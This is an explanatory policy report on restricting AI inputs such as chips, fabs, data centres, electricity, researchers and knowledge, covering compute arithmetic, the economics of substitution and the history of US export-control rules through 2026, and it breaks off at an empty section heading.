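# Slowing or steering AI by restricting its inputs: chips, chip factories, data centres, electricity, researchers and knowledge

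## What AI is built from and what it means to restrict it

Restricting the inputs of artificial intelligence (AI) means limiting who can get what developers need to build AI systems: specialised computer chips, the factories and machines that make them, data centres, electricity, skilled researchers and technical knowledge. Governments already do this. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers. Export controls require a government licence before certain goods or know-how can go to certain countries, firms or people. Some researchers want governments to restrict the same inputs to slow or stop AI development everywhere.

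### Training, inference and the arithmetic of compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the model works through a very large set of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The result is a long file of numbers. For the largest models that developers publish for download, the file is about one terabyte (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026), which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

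Running a finished model, which is called inference, needs far less hardware than training one. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running one copy takes a few. Yet most of the world's AI chips are used for inference, because so many people use the models at once. A chip shortage can therefore stop a developer from training a leading model or limit how many customers a company serves, but it will do little to stop someone who already has the weights from running a single copy.

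*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power ("compute") as the three technical inputs to AI, and adds the people who combine them. Governments focus mostly on compute because chips are physical objects that, unlike datasets or published methods, nobody can copy at will.

The unit for compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research institute that keeps public databases on AI, gives the usual way to work out the size of a training run from its hardware:

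training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other; 30–50% is typical for a large run. Take GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI probably trained it on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each capable of about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Suppose that the run lasted 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 35% utilisation:

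25,000 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) × 0.35 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The duration and utilisation are illustrative assumptions, but the result agrees with the total in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. Such totals can be very rough. In Epoch AI's least certain class of estimates, which includes the one for GPT-4, the true figure could be higher or lower by a factor of about 31.

Because the four terms multiply, a developer can make up for less of one with more of another. A developer with half the chips can train for twice as long, so a rule that halves its supply may delay a run without preventing it. Training FLOP can also be estimated without knowing the hardware. For the common type of language model, it is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of training examples × the number of passes through the data. An inspector who knows the size of a model and its dataset could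 use this estimate to check what a developer reports about its chips.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as much as GPT-4.

The compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability has been falling as researchers find better methods, a trend called algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of threefold a year, at which a model that required 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have required only about 1,000 in 2024. The rate is uncertain, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The cause is also uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the measured gains may result from growing compute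 budgets rather than a long series of separate inventions. If so, a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and would remain effective for longer than the past rate suggests.

### One chip, from design to power supply

The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, is a convenient chip to follow because analysts still convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". By January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

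An AI chip begins as a set of design files. Nvidia, an American company, designs chips and has other companies manufacture them. Its engineers write an abstract description of the circuit, which specialised software turns into a physical layout. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, explains that designers tailor a chip to one manufacturing process, using technical data from the factory, and that a leading chip takes a year or longer to design.

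The factory, or fab, prints a chip's layout onto discs of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across. It coats each disc with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etches away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. It builds up the chip layer by layer this way, over hundreds of steps. The finest patterns need an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Most of its fabs are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

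A processor also needs memory to hold the numbers it is working on. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips connected by vertical wiring and comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. It is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on how many chips the industry could produce. TSMC then packages the parts together using a technique called CoWoS, which places the processor and six stacks of memory side by side on a shared base so that data can move between them quickly.

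Buyers install the finished chips in servers, typically eight to a server, and put the servers in a data centre. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with Epoch AI's allowances for the rest of the server and for cooling. A cluster of 100,000, roughly the number xAI used for Grok 4, therefore needs close to 140 megawatts. Newer sites are far larger. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, will cost about $32 billion and use as much electricity as Seattle. Its power will come first from gas-fired generators on the site and later also from the grid. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Electricity has no dominant supplier comparable to ASML or TSMC. Operators take it from a nearby grid or build their own plants, often with natural gas turbines.

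### What counts as a restriction

A restrictive strategy here means one that denies someone an input or limits how much of it they can have. A ban on selling chips to a country is one example. Another is a training threshold, a limit on training compute, measured in FLOP, above which a developer may not train a model or needs permission first.

Like most product law, rules on how people use AI deal with the finished product and not its inputs. Sastry and colleagues expect any regime for advanced AI to include such rules but doubt that they can be enough for the gravest risks. Copies of a model can run on a few chips in places that no regulator knows about, and thieves can steal weights that a company never released. Some harms also don't depend on how widely a model is used. If one person gets a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the design can spread without the model. Restricting inputs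 acts before there is a model to copy, but it is less precise, because the same chips also train harmless models. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, call compute controls "often a blunt tool" and would keep them for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.

Other policies increase the supply of inputs. The United States and the European Union subsidise chip factories, and several governments pay for computing centres that academics can use. These policies change who builds AI, and perhaps how fast they build it, without restricting anyone's access to inputs.

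Some measures are borderline cases of restriction. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. This was a reporting rule, not a restriction, because it measured an input without withholding any. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and colleagues mention a stranger case, a large reserve of compute that governments would buy and then release or hold back to adjust the pace of AI progress. Building up the reserve would restrict everyone else's supply of compute, while releasing it would increase that supply.

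### Three aims, and how they collide

Governments and researchers propose these measures for three reasons: to hold back a rival state, to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and small groups, and to slow or stop AI development by everyone.

A government that restricts inputs to hold back a rival usually wants its own companies to advance as fast as they can, and it succeeds if its lead grows or at least lasts. Algorithmic progress undermines this aim only to a limited extent. It lets the rival match older abilities with less compute, but as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the side with more chips can stay ahead.

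The same progress is much more harmful when it reaches criminals and small groups, because the threat they pose depends on a model's absolute ability. Once a model can do something dangerous, the existence of a better one elsewhere does little to reduce that threat. Some relevant systems also need little compute. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Heim and colleagues use it to show that a limit low enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size would also catch a great many harmless ones. Restricting inputs can delay when a small group could train a powerful general model itself, but it does much less once the weights of such a model are in circulation.

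A country that wants to slow or stop everyone must accept the limit itself. Barnett describes a regime based on a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues. States would forbid training above a threshold, gather all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they leave the factories, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and verify each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models. Barnett argues that slowing AI or steering it towards safer methods would require largely the same measures as halting it, because in each case a government has to know who is training what.

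A measure can serve one of these aims and defeat another. A ban on selling AI chips to China holds back a rival for as long as Chinese firms cannot make enough comparable chips themselves. But it also gives those firms a strong reason to build their own supply chain, which would make a worldwide limit far harder to police because chips would come from more places. After US controls restricted its access to TSMC, Huawei began producing its Ascend chips through a separate chain, which is still small. Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. How much the controls contributed to this separate chain is disputed, since, as Sastry and colleagues note, China was working towards independence in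 chips long before 2022. By contrast, Barnett recommends controls on chipmaking machines for the sake of a future worldwide limit, because they keep the number of places that can make advanced chips small.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of controlling AI through hardware predates today's AI. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that a government or world body could delay whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, by regulating chip factories worldwide. Emulation would need enormous computing power and therefore ever cheaper processors, which come only from a small number of extremely expensive factories that are vulnerable to government action. Gwern credits Berglas with a similar informal proposal between 2009 and 2012. The essay also contains an early version of the idea that restrictions can steer AI as well as slow it,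 since more expensive hardware would hurt brain emulation most and so favour AI that relies on clever algorithms. Gwern declines to argue that anyone *should* restrict hardware, and points out that slower economic growth leads to deaths.

Tim Hwang drew attention to the role of compute in AI governance in 2018, but the importance of chips was still debatable when the US introduced its controls. Shortly before the controls, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that the growth of training compute would soon slow and advised governments to invest in talented researchers "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power". Over the following years, training compute grew faster than CSET had predicted.

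On 7 October 2022 the US government barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the machines and software that China would need to make its own. The aim was to hold back a rival, but later proposals had wider purposes. In 2023 several authors suggested requiring developers to have a licence to use very large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues examined but did not endorse physical caps on how many chips can work together, and training runs that could start only with the consent of several parties. In 2025 Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that would halt the largest training runs worldwide. Barnett's 2026 paper proposes a more limited first step, in which governments that see no reason to stop AI today would keep the ability to do so later through measures such as tracking chips and acting against smugglers. Much of this would also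 be useful to a government concerned only with China.

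## Choosing which input to restrict

A government first has to choose which input to restrict, whether it wants to hold back one rival or slow everyone. Most proposals would restrict compute. The usual case for this comes from Sastry and colleagues, who argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or people because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

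### Four properties of a governable input

Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, along with large amounts of power and cooling, and building permits. Epoch AI, an institute with no powers of inspection, had mapped an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites by September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) put the figure at about 27% two months earlier, so much of the remainder may be not yet mapped rather than hidden. A developer could conceal a site underground or inside another industrial plant, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. Finding a site also doesn't reveal what its chips are computing.

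An input is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. The owner of a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip running one person's work can't run another's at the same time. But nobody can recall a published algorithm. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Inspectors can also count chips and measure their speed, which makes compute quantifiable, but the choice of unit matters. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents compare chips by peak operations per second, which its *AI Chip Sales* calls an imperfect proxy for real performance. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute measured by peak speed grew only 2.6-fold. The inference measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A limit written only in operations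 per second would have missed much of the growth in inference capacity.

The supply chain is most concentrated in manufacturing, where ASML and TSMC have almost no competitors for the most advanced work. Chip design is becoming less concentrated. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

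Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate algorithms low on detectability and excludability, and medium on the other two. They rate skilled people medium on everything except quantifiability, which they rate low because measures such as citation counts vary between fields and favour older researchers.

### What the four properties leave out

An input can have all four properties and still be a poor choice, because they describe only how easily a government can control it, not what the control would achieve or what harm it would do. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades dozens of measures by technological readiness. Tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers gets the same grade, "high", as tracking shipments of chips, although tracking people intrudes on their liberty in a way that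 tracking chips does not.

So the designer of a restriction also has to find out what can replace the input, how soon the restriction will affect AI development, who else it will hurt, and whether anyone can undo it.

The table applies the eight tests to six inputs. In the first four rows, the ratings for chips, researchers and knowledge are the ones Sastry and colleagues gave to compute, talent and algorithms. The other judgements are inferences from how each input is made and used.

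| | Chips | Fabs | Data centres | Electricity | Researchers | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable? | High: thousands together need a large building and much power | High: few exist, and each is huge and expensive | High: cooling plant, power lines and permits give them away | Medium: utilities notice large loads, but generators on site are less visible | Medium: employers are often public, projects are not | Low: ideas travel in files and conversations |
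| Excludable? | High: the holder can refuse other users | High: a fab cannot expand without machines from a few suppliers | High: the operator can cut off a customer | Medium: a grid can refuse a site, which may then burn gas | Medium: states can refuse visas, but people keep their skills | Low: nobody can recall a published method |
| Quantifiable? | High: inspectors can count chips and test their speed | Medium: silicon discs are countable, but many become other products | High: chips and power set an upper limit on a site's computing | High: meters record it, though newer chips do more per watt | Low: no good measure of talent exists | Medium: efficiency gains become measurable only afterwards |
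| Concentrated supply? | High: TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips | High: only ASML makes EUV machines | Medium: five companies hold most AI compute, but others can build | Low: many producers and fuels | Medium: a few companies employ many leading people, but universities everywhere train more | Medium: leading companies find much of it, but not all |
| Replaceable? | Partly: by older chips, chips rented abroad or better methods | Hardly: EUV machines took decades to develop | Partly: by smaller sites or sites abroad | Largely: by generators on site | Partly: by compute and AI systems; new people take years to train | Largely: others can rediscover it |
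| How soon does it bite? | Within months for growth; existing chips keep working for years | Later still: working fabs keep producing unless they too must close | At once for a working site, after years for a planned one | At once if a site loses power, later if only new connections stop | Slowly: a visa ban affects arrivals, not people already there | Slowly: published methods stay in use |
| Who else does it hurt? | Developers of harmless AI, scientists, chip sellers | Makers and buyers of phones and computers | Cloud customers, many of whom do not use AI | Few if one site loses power, whole regions if supply shrinks | The researchers themselves, and universities | Science, including research on safety |
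| Can it be undone? | Sales can resume, but a rival's new chip industry remains | Slowly: skills and lost production take years to rebuild | Quickly for an idle site, slowly for one never built | Quickly, by reconnecting | Partly: people who left may not return | Secrecy can end, but a leak cannot |

The best choice depends on the aim. A government holding back a rival over a decade can accept that restrictions on fabs work slowly, and it benefits because fabs are hard to replace. In an emergency, a government would have to act on data centres or their power supply, because nothing else in the table stops a training run that has already begun.

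### Stock and flow

A ban on selling chips stops new ones from being added but leaves the existing stock in use. If the stock would otherwise have multiplied by *g* in a year, then after a year of the ban it is 1/*g* of what it would have been. With growth of 2.5 times a year, that is 40%.

Published growth rates don't all measure the same thing. Josh You's 2.5-fold annual rate, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, is for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. The total stock grew somewhat faster. Li's figure of 2.6 is the most recent, while in January 2026 Emberson put the average since 2022 at 3.3, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At 2.6, a worldwide ban on deliveries would leave 38% of the computing power expected without a ban after one year, and 15% after two. At 3.3, it would leave 30% and 9%.

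These percentages compare the stock with what it would have been without a ban. Developers would have no less compute than on the day the ban began, and at first they would gain some. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. If a ban had begun then, working compute would still have grown by between a quarter and two thirds as buyers installed the chips they already had.

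Leading developers could also outbid other users for existing chips. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If it had acquired half of all the chips sold by then, its compute would have grown sixfold, equivalent to about 15 months of growth at its recent rate of fourfold a year. This is an extreme case, but it shows why a ban on new chips might not slow the leading developers until well after it had begun to hurt everyone else.

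Restricting chips works better against a rival, because the stock elsewhere keeps growing. About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, according to Epoch AI. If China could neither buy nor make another chip while everyone else's stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, its share would fall to about 4%. China makes some of its own chips, so its share would actually fall less.

Restrictions further up the supply chain take longer to have an effect. Suppose governments stop fabs from expanding but let them keep making as many chips, of the same quality, as in the past year. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in that year, 62% of its present size was added during the year. Adding the same amount again would bring it to 1.62 times its present size a year from now, which is 62% of the total expected without the restriction. After two years, it would be 33% of the expected total.

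Barnett and colleagues think a worldwide moratorium on producing AI chips could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without control of existing chips, provided that nobody has yet built the compute such AI requires. The plan's weak point is that this condition may no longer hold. If the compute already exists, stopping production comes too late and governments would have to control the chips in use, which is much more intrusive. Each year of waiting makes this more likely, because the stock of compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year.

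The opposite mistake is to stop training but let the stock of chips grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that has paused and a follower, six months behind, that might secretly keep training. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. After two years of installing chips, it would need only 5.7, so the leader would have much less time to discover the breach and respond. Deterring a breach therefore takes more and more monitoring, and in the paper's main example the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. These numbers are illustrative, since Gan assumes both the payoffs to each country and that compute doubles every six months, which is faster than Epoch AI's recent figures. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact rate, so a government that wants a long pause has a reason to limit new chips as well as training.

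### How far researchers can replace compute

A developer that is short of chips can hire more researchers, who may design experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them. Economists describe this kind of trade with a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is the effective research effort, K the compute used for research, L the researchers' labour and γ the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ per cent. When σ approaches 0, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, and the scarcer one determines the output. When σ is exactly 1, the formula above is undefined, and its limit, K^γ × L^(1−γ), replaces it.

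Take equal weights, set both inputs to 1, and cut compute to a half. At an elasticity of 2, output is (0.5 × √0.5 + 0.5)² = 0.73. The other values follow in the same way:

| Compute left | Elasticity near 0 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| One tenth | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| One hundredth | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Whether the elasticity is 1 or 2 matters little for a mild restriction but a great deal for a severe one. Below 1, there is also a limit to how much output a developer can gain by adding researchers. At an elasticity of 0.5, a developer that has lost half its compute can't fully recover its old output with any number of researchers. The results also depend on the weight given to each input. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a weight on compute of about two thirds, at which halving compute leaves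 63% of the original output if the elasticity is 1.

Earlier work, such as *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), used an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 1 as its main assumption. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's ratio of compute to staff changed as the relative price changed. Their first version gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can readily replace compute. The second gives −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't replace compute at all.

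The two versions measure compute in different units. The first counts calculations, which became far cheaper relative to researchers. Companies bought so many more of them that wages shrank as a share of spending, as one would expect if the two are substitutes. The second counts experiments close to the size of a leading model. These became more expensive because the models grew, but companies spent a larger share on them, as one would expect if they couldn't do without them. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right unit, adding the size of the leading models to the regression should have made no difference, but it reversed the result. However, the first version uses better data.

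Neither version has good data. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio could bias the elasticity if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it stayed constant.

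Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and don't offer a new estimate. They would like AI companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper test would use AI agents in place of the staff. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

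AI systems are taking over some of the researchers' work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that human researchers take years to train, whereas a company can add artificial ones as fast as it can add compute. But artificial researchers also run on chips. If AI did all the research, halving a developer's chips would halve both the labour and the compute for experiments, and output would fall to 0.50 at every elasticity. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, gives an early measurement of how far extra reasoning can make up for less experimental compute. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 model used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently when it spent more compute on reasoning, though the uncertainty range (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain, and the total cost rose by 53%. Because the extra reasoning also uses chips, a developer under a chip limit might gain little from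 it.

### Is compute merely the easiest input to see?

A sceptic might say that governments restrict compute because they can count it, and miss the inputs that matter most. This view has some support. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about as much compute as was already in use. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress may come from better data, and Sastry and colleagues rate data as hard to detect. They also admit that their focus on deep learning, which uses an unusually large amount of compute, biases them towards seeing compute as important.

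Developers' spending is the best evidence against the objection, since they have no reason to prefer inputs that regulators can see. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, with the rest going to everything else, including chips. If companies minimise their costs, an input's share of spending shows how much a little more of it would add to output. By that measure, compute matters at least as much as people do. Growing compute budgets may also explain part of the progress credited to ideas, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that past estimates can't separate the two. But the same paper also lists ways researchers might manage with less compute, such as getting better at using small training runs to predict the results of large ones.

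For leading general models, then, compute is a reasonable choice on its merits. The objection is stronger for small specialised models such as AlphaFold 2, and for any ability that better methods have already made possible with little compute. A limit on chips also gives developers a reason to seek progress through data and methods instead. If the true elasticity is closer to 2.58 than to zero, much of that progress will come from work that inspectors cannot count.

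## Writing a restriction on chips

Anyone who writes a restriction on chips has to decide which chips it covers, which buyers it applies to and which uses it forbids. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has redrawn its limits on AI chips repeatedly since October 2022, often because a company had found or built something just outside them.

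### Two conditions in 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it used, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, not counting its connections to memory, according to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022). The licence requirement applied only to China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), and came with a "presumption of denial", meaning officials refuse an application unless they have a good reason to grant it.

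Multiplying by the length of the numbers allows a single limit to cover chips that work at different precisions. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the result is about 15,800 in both cases. The condition on links between chips was meant to single out chips suited to supercomputers and large training runs, where slow links leave chips idle.

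Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of about 5,000 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the rule appeared, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, which calculated just as fast but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia only had to make its chips fail one, and it chose to reduce link speed, which hurt its customers less. Engineers can partly make up for slow links by arranging a training run so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

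### TPP and performance density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on links. It kept the measure of speed, renamed total processing performance (TPP), and controlled exports of every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800.

A limit on TPP alone would have had an obvious gap, since a buyer could replace one large chip with several small ones made by the same process. So the bureau added a second measure:

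performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor silicon in square millimetres

A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now came under full control if its density was 5.92 or more. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of silicon and a density of 19.4. If Nvidia split the design into four chips, each would have a TPP of about 4,000 but the same density, so the rule would still apply. Nvidia would have to split it into ten to get below 1,600, and the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

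Less powerful chips fell into a second band, which exporters could ship to China if they notified the bureau first and it did not object. This band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it fell just outside the band.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links between chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
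|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Inside | Inside |
| A800 | 5,000 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | Outside | Inside |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Inside | Inside |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Outside | Inside |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Outside | Outside |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Inside | Inside |

The 2023 limits worked better than those of 2022. To comply with them, Nvidia had to use a full-sized piece of advanced silicon for the H20, a chip with 15% of the H100's calculation speed. Its low speed made the H20 a poor choice for training, but it had faster memory than the H100. When a language model generates text, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory bandwidth often matters more for inference than calculation speed does. The bureau had set its threshold with training in mind, and inference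 then became a larger share of AI companies' chip use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also had to decide how much notice to give. Some companies had complained that only specialists could understand the 2022 rule, that other companies would refuse lawful sales to be safe, and that they needed more time to prepare. The bureau simplified the calculations but rejected long delays. It replied that six months' notice in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

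The same rule required exporters to get a licence for many more countries, though officials would usually approve those applications. But they would usually refuse an application if the company buying the chips or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a country in "Group D:5", the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China. This applied wherever the chips were going. Without this headquarters test, a Chinese company could have bought chips through a subsidiary in a country with easier rules.

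### Reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

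In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau had learned from the H20 to limit memory as well as processing power. The rule also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it appeared, so nobody can design a new chip to fit just under the limits. One existing chip, AMD's MI325X, is just under the TPP limit at about 20,900.

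Other conditions protect the American lead. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch. The easier policy covers only exports from the United States, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* points out. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States, incur a 25% tariff and pass the test before it can go on to China.

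The government's argument for these sales was commercial as well as strategic. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar case to the Senate in December 2026. He argued in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) that the United States is best served when the world builds AI on American technology, provided that Americans get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Case-by-case review depends on officials having the time and freedom to refuse. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

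For months the approvals led to few sales. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, July 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had licences. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large imports, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. How much compute a rule lets through therefore depends on the importing government as well as the exporting one.

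### The AI Diffusion Rule

Between the H20's launch and the first attempt to stop its sale, the Biden administration tried to regulate advanced chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced licence requirements for these chips and for the weights of the most powerful closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*). Eighteen close allies would have had almost free access. Most other countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with further routes to chips for companies that met security standards. Countries under an arms embargo would have got almost nothing.

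The earlier limits set a threshold for each chip but did not restrict how many permitted chips a buyer could collect. The quotas addressed this by limiting total TPP, which required Washington to decide how much compute countries such as India and Switzerland should have. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them.

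It left the Diffusion Rule's text in the regulations for another 18 months, which created doubt about an older provision. The rule had moved the headquarters test of 2023 to a different paragraph, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, and companies could wonder whether the test had been suspended too. The bureau did not issue guidance until 31 May 2026, when it confirmed that the test still applied to Chinese companies' chip purchases abroad, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports. Data centres that had received such chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice. A government that abandons a rule needs to state which older provisions in it still apply.

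### The rule of November 2026

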